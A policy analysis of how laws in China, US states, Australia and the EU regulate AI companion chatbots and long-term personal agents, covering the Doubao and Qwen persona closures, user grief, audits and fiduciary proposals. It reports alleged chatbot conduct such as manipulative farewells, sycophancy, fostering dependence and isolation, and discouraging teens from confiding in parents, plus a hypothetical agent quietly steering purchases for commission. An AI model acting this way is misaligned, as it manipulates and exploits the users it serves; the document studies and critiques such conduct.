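Most of the changes lightened the duties, but the rule for minors became much stricter. The final text also dropped a ban on simulating elderly users' relatives.

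An operator that detects signs of dependence must show the user a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from an AI. The final text limits calls to a user's family to grave situations, which reduces the risk that a mistaken call exposes a private conversation. Dropping the mandatory human takeover may also have been wise. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that the crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly joined a conversation the user thought was private.

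The exit rule prohibits manipulative farewells such as "one more thing", because they prolong the conversation after the user has asked to leave. The final text also bans operators from excessively catering to users or inducing dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships.

The rules apply regardless of how many users a service has. A new companion app with 5,000 users must submit a security assessment when it launches, remind users of the time and keep minors away from virtual partners. Reaching 100,000 monthly users also triggers an assessment, even if the product hasn't changed.

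The fines are negligible for a company as large as ByteDance. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), serious violations can bring a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if they harm someone's life or health. The power to order a company to stop providing the service is a much stronger threat.

### Why the big assistants removed their characters

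Tencent's Yuanbao closed its "agent" feature on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed theirs on 15 July. These "agents" were mostly characters that users could create and talk to, which China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) distinguishes from agents that shop, book or automate work. Some Doubao and Qwen characters were built for language learning and writing practice, so a language tutor with a persona could disappear even though the rules exclude education that doesn't involve sustained emotional interaction.

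The Measures don't ban virtual partners for adults, so the companies had other options. In its notice, Doubao attributed the closure only to an adjustment of product functions. Nandu's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) gives two outside explanations. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, thought the companies feared that tools would gain emotional memory and gradually become companions. They had too many user-made agents to check each one. Tian Feng, who researches the AI industry, thought the cheapest way to comply was to remove this risk from the main app.

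Doubao had more than 8 million agents in May 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). ByteDance could afford to review each one for a minute, which would take about 133,000 hours, or 67 people working for a year. But reading a character's description wouldn't show whether someone had confided in it every night for months, and the definition depends on that kind of use. A behaviour-based trigger is therefore difficult for a company to apply before people have used a character, especially when users write the characters.

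Commercial motives may have contributed too. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters, which stayed open. Two other companion apps, Xingye and Zhumengdao, also stayed open, with new restrictions. Xingye's mode for minors offered fewer characters and closed between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. So closure wasn't the only possible response, though these apps' safeguards and functions may have differed from Doubao's.

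The Chinese companies moved companionship out of their general assistants, while the exclusions for embedded services in Idaho and Nebraska give companies a reason to put chatbots inside larger apps. A separate companion app can check ages and show reminders without interrupting someone who is writing a report. Separation does less for people who become attached to the general assistant, which remained available.

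### What users lost

Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, according to the Associated Press report *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (ABC News, 2026). In *"擦边"，一夜终结* (China Newsweek, 2026), a woman described using an agent to recreate the voice and personality of her boyfriend, who had died in a car accident in June. Four days after she finished the agent, she learned that it would close, and felt she had lost him again.

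The broadest study of these reactions is *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the social media platform RedNote for posts from 10 April to 10 August and found 4,035 with images. A language model classified 1,556 of them as potentially relevant. In a check against 200 posts labelled by people, the model identified 92.5% of the relevant posts, and 93.7% of the posts it selected were relevant. The researchers then sampled 120 posts from before, during and after the closures. Thirty-one were no longer accessible, which left 89 posts, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. Human analysts sorted each contribution using 21 categories and looked for broader themes.

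Many users tried to save their companions by exporting conversations, moving character descriptions to other apps, or rebuilding the companion with a model on their own computer. The records often weren't enough. Some rebuilt companions forgot shared events or invented new ones, while others remembered the facts but spoke differently. After the migration, one person felt they had lost a lover a second time. Others were satisfied and thought the same companion had returned.

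Users shared tools and instructions for rebuilding, but some had no computer to do it on. Some Doubao users wanted to give Maoxiang bad reviews to pressure ByteDance, but Maoxiang users objected that this would endanger their own companions. Several people said they would have accepted identity checks or fees to keep an existing relationship. Users also proposed longer notice, complete exports and read-only access to old conversations.

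This is good evidence of how the closures could hurt people, but not of how many they hurt. People with strong feelings are more likely to post, and of the 34 posts sampled from after the closures, 14 had disappeared. Yuan and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the distress lasted or whether the rules caused any particular closure.

One woman in Sixth Tone's report had modelled an agent on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it in about eight months, well over 100 a day. She described her use as an addiction that made her cling to the past. When the agent closed, she was overcome with grief, paid for a replacement elsewhere, and said she would pay to have the old one back. Her case is hard for both sides because the companion may have been bad for her, but its sudden removal seems to have hurt her too.

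### Replika and GPT-4o

Similar reactions had followed two earlier changes outside China. One came in February 2023, when the company behind Replika removed romantic and intimate features after Italy's data protection authority took action against it. Users could still log in and talk to their companions, but some concluded from the changed behaviour that their companion was no longer the same entity. Yuan and colleagues review studies that documented users' grief and anger. In March, the company restored the earlier version for people who had joined before the change.

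OpenAI made a product decision to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After protests, it restored the model for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o, and many described the loss in terms of a relationship. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so people can evidently grieve for an AI model even when the product isn't sold as a companion.

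The three cases had different causes, and the Replika case shows that a company can disrupt a relationship without closing anything. In all three, the people who suffered were those who had become attached, the same people a rule about dependence is supposed to protect. A regulator that counts dependence as a harm should therefore also count the distress its intervention may cause.

Grief doesn't prove that the companions should have stayed, because ending a harmful human relationship can also be painful. To find out whether users were better off, researchers could track loneliness, sleep and time with friends for a year among people who lost a Doubao agent and similar people whose Maoxiang companions continued. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who chose a dedicated companion app may have been more attached from the start.

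The Measures give users little protection when a relationship ends. Operators must let users copy their conversations and must announce a closure in advance if they can, but the text sets no minimum notice period. Doubao let people view and save their agents' data until 15 October, three months after the closure. Qwen told users in its notice to save theirs before the service ended and mentioned no later period for retrieving it. A fixed period for retrieving data would have put little burden on the companies and wouldn't have required them to keep a risky service running.

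### Enforcement since July

Regulators acted against some products before the rules took effect. In May, after Nandu's reporters found sexualised characters and youth modes that were easy to skip in several companion apps, the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district had one of the apps, EchoMe, withdrawn for changes. Tian told Nandu that Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 agents in a special campaign. These actions relied on other powers, so they aren't evidence of how the new trigger works.

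In July, the CAC began a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Its targets included AI software with unsuitable characters and suggestive content, according to Peng (2026), in *AI伴侣乱象调查续*. Peng also describes a 15 July test of Miaowu Xiaoshouji, another companion app, which had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including some described as 16-year-old girls. By September, a separate campaign against misuse of AI had entered its second phase. It covers violations of minors' rights, fake information and impersonation, according to *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) on the CAC's website.

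It is unclear whether regulators have fined any company under the Measures themselves. The campaigns have concentrated on sexual content and minors, where violations are fairly easy to recognize. It is much less certain how regulators would handle an adult's gradual dependence on a general assistant. Zhang told Nandu that companies have no quantitative standard for deciding when they have induced addiction or when a user's distress requires a person to step in.

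Supporting standards were still to come when the rules took effect, according to a standards official quoted in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026). Until regulators define "sustained" or punish someone for misjudging it, companies have to guess where the boundary lies. The largest ones have so far guessed cautiously, to their users' detriment.

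## Which duties fit which trigger, and can one law use both?

A company can carry out a duty only if it controls the relevant part of the system and gets the information it needs in time. A compute threshold applies to the developer during training, before the public has used the model. At that point the developer can test whether the model gives useful help with a pathogen, add safeguards, and delay release if they don't work. After release it can report serious incidents. But a developer that only supplies models to other companies can't tell a particular teenager to take a break, because it doesn't run the service she uses.

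A relational trigger applies to the operator, which can see how long someone has been talking and whether they have mentioned suicide. The operator also controls the persona, memory and notifications. But an operator that rents its model may have little power to retrain it, and would be a poor choice to put in charge of testing the model for knowledge of bioweapons. OpenAI both trains and runs ChatGPT, so it could reasonably owe both relational and capability duties.

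### What companion laws ask of operators

Fraser and colleagues sort the rules for companion chatbots into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" restrict access or content, relational measures address how a chatbot treats people over time, and accountability measures include complaints procedures and reports to a regulator. They think a good law needs all three. They compared the 2025 laws of California and New York with Australia's online safety code and OpenAI's policies, and judged OpenAI's relational measures the most advanced, although nobody outside the company could enforce them.

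Crisis protocols are probably the least controversial duty. Tobey and colleagues found them in all twelve state companion laws, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot. Oregon requires "additional intervention" when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the law doesn't define that term. Washington's protocol must also cover eating disorders, so an operator has to distinguish a dangerous request from an ordinary question about calories. The need for a crisis protocol doesn't depend on a relationship, since someone may mention suicide in a first message.

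Reminders are easy to implement, but they do less. New York requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Washington does the same for adults and shortens the interval to an hour for minors. Oregon's three-hour reminder for minors also suggests a break, as California's does for now. Few people will ever see a three-hour reminder. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI statement reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). That average may hide a few very heavy users, the people the reminder is for, but someone who confides in a chatbot for twenty minutes every night would never get the three-hour reminder.

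The notices also rest on the doubtful theory that people become attached because they forget they are talking to a machine. Many people already know this and learn nothing new from a notice. Fraser and colleagues note that some may deliberately treat the machine as human because that makes the conversation more rewarding. A notice may still help someone who is confused, and a suggestion to take a break may help for other reasons, so Fraser and colleagues consider notices worthwhile but insufficient.

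Oregon and Washington go further by restricting how chatbots behave towards minors. Oregon bars outputs that "simulate emotional dependence". Read literally, this covers a chatbot that claims it can't cope without the user, but it may not cover one that convinces the user she can't cope without the chatbot, which is surely the greater worry. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the phrase is undefined and could cover many common chatbot behaviours.

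Washington's list is more specific and includes excessive praise, imitating a romantic relationship, discouraging breaks, promoting isolation from family, prompting the user to return for emotional support, and encouraging purchases to maintain the relationship. An operator can test for most of these, for example by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' farewell test, but "excessive" praise is harder to measure. A girl whose stepfather hits her may also need advice on whom not to tell, and the ban on encouraging children to keep things from "trusted adults" could stop a chatbot from giving it. California's newest law handles this better, because it expressly lets chatbots give children information about abuse and neglect.

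Connecticut uses a capability test as a duty. According to Tobey and colleagues, a company can't offer a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, including, with narrow exceptions, offering mental health services. A company could run this test before launch. But the objection that led Governor Newsom to veto California's AB 1064 also applies, since a company's safest response may be to exclude minors altogether.

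### California's audit law

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, adds much of the accountability that Fraser and colleagues found missing from California's 2025 law. From July 2027, an operator that allows child users must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. In the text published by CalMatters, those risks include severe and foreseeable emotional harm. The operator must describe how it tested for each harm, explain any decision to rely only on public benchmarks, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

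Independent auditors then check whether the operator has complied. The first audit is due by 2029, or before launch for products released later, and the lead auditor signs the results under penalty of perjury. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause. The public sees only a high-level summary. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million.

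Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, though they must still do the risk assessments. The exemption spares small companies a heavy cost, but it probably also covers most companion startups, whose products depend most on attachment. Auditors can easily confirm that a company has a policy against encouraging reliance, but it is much harder to confirm that the policy makes teenagers rely on the chatbot less.

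The transition to SB 1119 may leave children in California with less protection under these statutes for six months than they have now. SB 1119 deletes the duties that SB 243 imposed for known minors, including the three-hour reminder and the measures against sexually explicit material. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect with the act on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties don't begin until 1 July. The crisis protocol for all users would remain.

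### Rules that need no relational trigger

Australia's code for "designated internet services" covers services that can generate or provide access to harmful content, so it avoids the question of what counts as a relationship. It applies to chatbots, pornography sites and file storage such as Dropbox. Fraser and colleagues explain that a provider of generative AI must assess how likely its system is to produce sexual material, self-harm material or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages and restrict access. If the risk is medium, it can do that or reduce the risk of harmful outputs. The industry drafted the code, but the eSafety Commissioner approved it and enforces it with penalties of up to A$49.9 million.

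The code also binds platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. They must require customers to comply with Australian law, enforce those terms, handle complaints and report to the commissioner. This gives a regulator some influence over open-weight models, which companion laws barely cover. A platform could stop offering a model that people use to build abusive companions, though it couldn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

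The code's trigger works well for a chatbot that describes methods of suicide, but not for one that gradually persuades a lonely man to stop seeing his friends without ever producing forbidden content. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that the code has few relational measures, though the commissioner could add some through guidance on risk assessment. They still consider it the most balanced of the regimes they studied. The paper discloses that one of them, Raffaele Ciriello, has an honorary advisory role with the commissioner.

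The EU AI Act has two relevant rules that apply whatever the size of the model. Article 50 requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure rule has the same weakness as the American notices. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

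Article 5 of the EU AI Act could cover a companion chatbot that manipulates a grieving widow into spending her savings. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that says "one more thing" when a user tries to leave, because the harm is too small each time. Slow dependence is also difficult to fit into the ban, since the chatbot may not have distorted any single decision. So the EU has a rule against the worst relational conduct, but that rule requires little of operators before their conduct gets that bad.

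### Suing under laws that already exist

American states can sue chatbot companies before companion laws take effect. Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer-protection and privacy statutes. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

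On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. Iowa's complaint alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona's alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it. OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and will keep improving them. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also have chatbot laws that take effect in 2027, but their attorneys general evidently thought the consumer-protection laws were enough to start with.

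These suits need no definition of a companion. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and misled people about its safety. That theory would work equally well against a companion app or a general assistant. It also has support beyond the eight states. *AB 2023* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes a letter in which 42 attorneys general called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", a consumer-law term for designs that impair people's choices.

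Some of the states' demands go well beyond how chatbots treat users. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), these demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. Consumer law can therefore be used against both emotional harm and the kind of risk that compute thresholds were meant to address. But a state judge would be an odd choice to decide what counts as demonstrating alignment, whereas a frontier law can at least specify who runs the tests and when.

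Litigation is slow, and a judgment binds only the defendant. OpenAI has asked for policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This request serves its interests as a defendant, but the point is fair. When Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its platforms, the new safeguards didn't bind its competitors, though Meta soon urged them to adopt similar ones.

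### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues want companion chatbot providers to owe a broad duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They argue that lists of specific risks miss the underlying problem, which is that a company profits from other people's reliance on it and controls the terms of the relationship. The law often imposes heavier obligations on people in that position. The duty would apply in addition to specific rules, so a company that had followed all of those rules could still be in breach.

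This proposal would cover harms nobody thought to list. When Doubao closed its characters, for example, a duty to act in users' best interests might have required longer notice and complete exports. But companies would find it hard to know in advance what the duty requires. Fraser and colleagues suggest that regulators and companies could develop guidance together, and that legal concepts such as reasonableness could limit liability, but they leave most of the detail for later work.

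They also expect industry pressure to turn any broad duty into a list of specific ones, as they say happened with Britain's online safety law. California's SB 1119 changed in a similar way. Earlier versions would have required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to a minor, but the final text dropped that duty and kept the specific ones.

A duty of care wouldn't remove the need for a trigger either. Someone still has to decide who counts as a provider of companion chatbots. The makers of general assistants could argue that they don't, and companies will fight harder over this if the duty is stronger. Ordinary negligence law avoids the question because everyone must take reasonable care, but it doesn't usually require a company to put its customers' interests first.

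### The free-speech objection

Companies can argue that restrictions on what a chatbot tells people violate the First Amendment, and courts are usually most suspicious of rules that depend on content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, even though the state said it was protecting children. A ban on excessive praise by chatbots looks vulnerable for the same reason, since a regulator would have to read the reply to know whether it broke the law.

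A chatbot's output might not be protected speech. In the Setzer case, Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025 that she wasn't prepared to hold that it was at that stage of the case. The case settled before an appeals court reviewed her view, so states would be unwise to rely on it.

Many duties, such as session limits and disabled push notifications, regulate how a product works rather than the ideas it expresses. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the federal appeals court for California refused to block most of the state's law on addictive social media feeds, but blocked its rule on displaying "like" counts because that rule depended on content. By that logic, SB 1119's time limits should be easier to defend in court than its rule on flattery. States also have more freedom to ban false commercial claims, such as a paid companion telling a customer that it is a real woman.

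Laws triggered by compute mostly regulate testing, security and reporting, so they are less exposed to free-speech challenges. A developer could still object that requiring it to publish its safety framework is a kind of compelled speech.

If a court struck down one duty, the rest of the law might survive. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California's SB 243 and Washington's law expressly provide for this, while Oregon's doesn't. But a general Oregon statute presumes that the remaining parts of a law stay in force.

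### The pre-emption objection

The other objection is that Congress should set one national rule. An operator in all three West Coast states already faces different reminder intervals and different tests for whether it knows a user is a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum expects some companies to adopt the strictest rule everywhere. A large company can afford to do that, but a small one may spend more on legal advice than on the safeguards.

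But Congress hasn't provided a replacement. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress that November to oppose another attempt. Federal chatbot proposals include the GUARD Act, the CHAT Act and the SAFE Bots Act, which is part of a larger package on children's safety. Their final wording would determine whether any of them overrides state duties or sets a minimum that states could exceed.

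Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal bill to override them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The order also told the bill's drafters to leave state child-safety laws alone, which gives laws protecting minors who use AI companions more political protection than laws such as California's SB 53. The exception might not cover protections for adults.

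### How two states already use both triggers

California and New York each have a frontier law with a compute threshold and separate laws for companion chatbots. Suppose OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT in late 2027. In California, SB 53's duties on catastrophic risk apply if the training run exceeded the threshold, and SB 1119 requires a fresh assessment of the risks to children if the model materially changes how ChatGPT performs. SB 1119 lets an operator reuse an assessment made for another law only if it has a substantially similar scope and effect, so a study of bioweapons risk would not qualify. In New York, the RAISE Act covers the model, one of the state's two companion laws covers crisis referrals, and the other covers the features that minors can use.

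Using both triggers duplicates some paperwork, but a company that avoids one set of duties can still be bound by the other. A developer that trains a model just below SB 53's threshold may escape that law, but any duties it has towards children still apply. A company that persuades a court that its assistant isn't a companion still has to manage catastrophic risk.

One statute could use both triggers if each had its own duties. Requiring a company to meet both would be a mistake, because a law for companions trained with more than 10^26 operations would miss a startup whose companion runs on a small model. Applying every duty to any company that met either trigger would be almost as bad, since the startup would have to publish a plan for preventing cyberattacks. SB 1119 takes a better approach, requiring companies that fit its relational definition to protect children and those that also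 meet its revenue threshold to pay for an audit.

Neither state deals properly with a model that another company uses in its app. Suppose a developer updates its model and the new version flatters people more, which suddenly changes the character a startup has built on it. Under SB 1119 the startup may have to assess the change, but it can't see how the developer trained the model, and it may not learn of the update until users complain. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to test for flattery or attachment, however much computation it used.

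European law requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limitations. A more useful duty would require developers to test for relationship-seeking behaviour, share the results with those companies, and notify them before an update changes that behaviour. Such tests are feasible, since Kirk and colleagues have rated 100 models for relationship-seeking. The natural trigger would be supplying a model for other companies' conversational products, whether or not the model passed a compute threshold.

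| Harm | Trigger that finds it best | Who can act | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Compute threshold, followed by capability tests | Developer, before release | Dangerous models trained with less compute |
| Encouragement of suicide | Open-ended conversation with the public | Operator, from launch | Models that people run on their own computers |
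| A child's attachment to a simulated friend or partner | Relational features, combined with the user's age | Operator, from launch | Children who pass as adults |
| An adult's gradual dependence | Relational behaviour in use | Operator, as the pattern appears | Attachment to an assistant that shows no affection |
| Manipulation that causes serious harm | The conduct itself, as in the EU's ban | Operator, or developer if training caused it | Small manipulations that add up |
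| False claims about safety | Consumer law | Attorney general, usually after the harm | Risks the company disclosed honestly |
| Sudden loss of a companion | An existing relationship with users | Operator, before closing or changing the service | Companies that go out of business overnight |
| A model update that makes another company's companion more manipulative | Supply of the model to other companies | Developer, by testing and warning the operator | Open-weight models that the operator modifies |

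## Would relationship-based rules reach agents that serve one person for years?

A person can come to depend on an AI system that shows no affection. Take a self-employed piano tuner whose agent has managed his calendar, answered his customers, planned his routes, renewed his insurance and paid his bills for three years. It has never flirted with him or asked how he feels. He stopped checking its work in the second year and no longer knows when his insurance runs out.

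Nobody has used one of the new mass-market agents for that long, because the main ones launched in autumn 2026. But they can already do almost everything the tuner's arrangement needs.

### What personal agents do now

Siegler (2026) reports in *Profoundly Proactive* that Meta's agent, Muse, was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch, but thinks most people have no idea what to do with such assistants. According to Fortune, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that over 10 million people had used Muse. That month Anthropic gave existing subscribers an assistant called Claude Duet, as Shao (2026) reports in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*.

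MK writes in *Your AI agent will run your errands* that agents of this kind run errands, read email and shop. ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), a summary of an Axios report, describes two agents with extensive access. Instinct connects to a user's email, messages, screen, audio and location, and can make phone calls. Grok Bot runs continuously on its own cloud computer and signs into the user's apps. ClawBeat's *The Battle to Be Your Personal AI Agent Is Here* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots are always on and offer help without being asked.

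The definitions in companion laws include memory and unprompted questions, but not authority over someone's mail or money. The tuner's agent is so important to him because it has that authority.

### Would companion laws cover the tuner's agent?

| Law | Does it cover the agent? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Unclear | The product can probably sustain a relationship, but the law exempts bots "used only for" productivity and similar purposes |
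| New York's 2025 law | Probably not | It remembers him and handles personal matters, but asks no unprompted emotional questions; its maker can also call it an efficiency tool |
| New York's 2026 law | Yes, with little effect on adults | It can respond on any topic, but the limits protect only minors and people whose age the operator hasn't checked |
| China's Interim Measures | Probably not | It provides no sustained emotional interaction, and the rules exclude work assistance without it |

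California's SB 243 might apply to the agent if a court looks at the whole product, which other users probably confide in, rather than at the tuner's own use, which is purely administrative. Even then, none of the law's duties concerns what the agent does with the tuner's money.

New York's 2026 law could affect the agent's user more, but only if he refused the age check. The agent then couldn't use personal information from earlier sessions, which would make it nearly useless for running his affairs.

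Under the Chinese rules, whether an agent is covered could change even if the product doesn't. Suppose the tuner's wife dies. The agent postpones his appointments and drafts replies to the condolence letters, and he starts talking to it about her every evening. If it responds with sustained emotional support, the rules may now cover it, even though it has no more control over his bank account than before.

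The productivity exclusions can therefore exempt a system that is persistent, remembers everything and has the user's complete trust. This is reasonable for laws that respond to the deaths of teenagers. It becomes a problem only if people assume that a law about relationships covers every relationship that could hurt someone.

### Needing it, and believing it

The tuner relies very little on his agent emotionally before his wife's death. He does rely on it practically, since he can no longer manage without it, and he relies on its judgement, since he accepts its decisions without checking them.

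People can have one of these without the others. A shopkeeper might be unable to do her accounts without an agent but still read every line it produces. Someone else might run his own life competently but let a chatbot decide whether he should leave his wife.

Practical reliance is fairly easy to test in principle. If the agent went offline for a week, the tuner could count the missed appointments and late bills. Reliance on the agent's judgement is harder to test. An operator can record how often he approves a suggestion, but a 99% approval rate could mean that he has stopped thinking or that the suggestions are good. To tell the difference, the operator would have to see whether he catches mistakes, perhaps by planting harmless ones, which few customers would welcome.

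Practical reliance leads to lock-in. If the provider doubled its price, the tuner would probably pay, because a competitor's agent would have to learn three years of arrangements. Namvarpour and colleagues describe how subscriptions, memory limits and corporate control can turn teenagers' attachment to companions into economic dependence. The tuner can become economically dependent without any attachment.

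He may also lose the skill to do the bookkeeping himself. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other factors may have contributed to the drop, and the result may not apply to bookkeeping. Losing a skill isn't always a harm, and it matters to the tuner mainly if the agent fails or he wants to stop using it.

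His reliance on the agent's judgement makes his purchases easy to steer. Suppose he spends $20,000 a year through the agent, and it chooses options that cost 3% more because the provider earns a commission on them. He loses $600 a year and probably never notices. Ten million people with the same arrangement would lose $6 billion a year. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument barely moved people's opinions, but that is little reassurance here because an agent that does the buying doesn't need to persuade anyone.

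### Theories that start from trust

The law already requires fiduciaries, such as lawyers, trustees and many financial advisers, to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. A human bookkeeper authorized to act for the tuner would owe him loyalty under ordinary agency law. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, doesn't treat a computer program as an agent, and the program's provider can write terms denying that the provider is his agent.

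Jack Balkin, in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), argued that some online companies should have fiduciary duties because of the information people entrust to them. These duties would arise when a company invites trust, collects sensitive information, and knows far more about its users than they can learn about it. The tuner's provider fits this description better than the social networks and search engines Balkin had in mind. His theory also offers an answer to the free-speech objection, since the law has long restricted what professionals may do with clients' confidences.

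In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company that depends on targeted advertising can't be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders. They also worried that calling dominant companies fiduciaries would make them look respectable and draw attention away from reducing their power. Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law, so a statute could put users first. That resolves the legal conflict, but the company would still have a commercial incentive to act against its users' interests. This incentive would be weaker for an agent funded by subscriptions than for a free one funded by commissions.

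Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). It would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. The duty again applies when a company has invited people's trust, made them vulnerable, and controls their data and online experience. "Best interests" is vague, and Richards and Hartzog suggest more specific rules for matters such as personalization and influence. The vagueness matters less for an agent than for a news feed, because the user has usually told the agent what he wants. If the tuner asked for the cheapest policy that covers his van, a court can check whether he got it.

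*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, defines assistants in general by their function, which is to plan and carry out actions for a user in line with that user's expectations. A law using this definition would cover the tuner's agent from the day he gave it a task, but would leave out a companion that only talks. The paper calls an assistant misaligned if it unduly favours its developer, its user or society over the others.

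They also separate trust in an assistant's competence from trust that it acts in the user's interests. After three years, the tuner has good evidence that his agent is competent, because his bills get paid. He has almost no evidence about whose interests it serves, since an agent that skimmed 3% would pay the bills just as punctually.

In *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and four colleagues point out that people's preferences change during a long relationship with an AI system, so satisfying their current preferences can't be the only test of whether it serves them well. A rule based on this theory would apply when a system and its user influence each other through repeated interaction. That would include the tuner, because the agent partly caused his wish never to see an invoice again. But a regulator could hardly apply the theory directly,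 because nobody knows what he would have wanted without the agent. It is more useful for deciding what a provider should study.

The closest of these proposals to a regulatory scheme comes from Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*. They sort systems into four tiers by design features:

| Tier | What puts a system there | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|
| 0, tool use | One-off, bounded tasks | Ordinary product safety |
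| 1, instrumental | Learns preferences and adapts | Explain the adaptation and let users control it |
| 2, affective | Persistent memory, emotional adaptation and conversational repair | Assess relational effects before release; monitor for dependence |
| 3, deep bond | Explicit companion design, a consistent persona and encouragement of daily use | Transition plans before changes; clinical oversight; protection for vulnerable users |

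A regulator could apply most of these tests before launch. A developer would complete a "relational impact assessment", modelled on environmental impact assessments, covering memory, persona, emotional mirroring and vulnerable users.

The tuner's agent has persistent memory but doesn't adapt to his emotions, so it seems to belong in tier 1, where Pasandi and Pasandi put recommendation algorithms and code assistants. Its provider would have to explain how it learns and let him adjust that. Only tier 3 includes the transition plan he would need if the agent changed or shut down. The scheme would work better if authority over someone's affairs could by itself place an agent in a higher tier.

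Pasandi and Pasandi also say that no regulatory instrument distinguishes emotional bonds with AI from using it as a tool. They compared seven general frameworks, including the EU AI Act, but not New York's and California's AI companion laws, which make that distinction. Their case for tier 3 rests partly on the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration, but the tuner's claim to fair notice doesn't depend on that.

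### When the provider goes bankrupt

When a relationship depends on one company, that company's bankruptcy can affect people's records. Character.AI, for example, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

Those assets included its users' conversations. The planned sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). Some users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" and "physician" characters, and the records included risk scores the company had given to flagged users, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). When two consumer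 groups tested a therapist character, it promised that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me", according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

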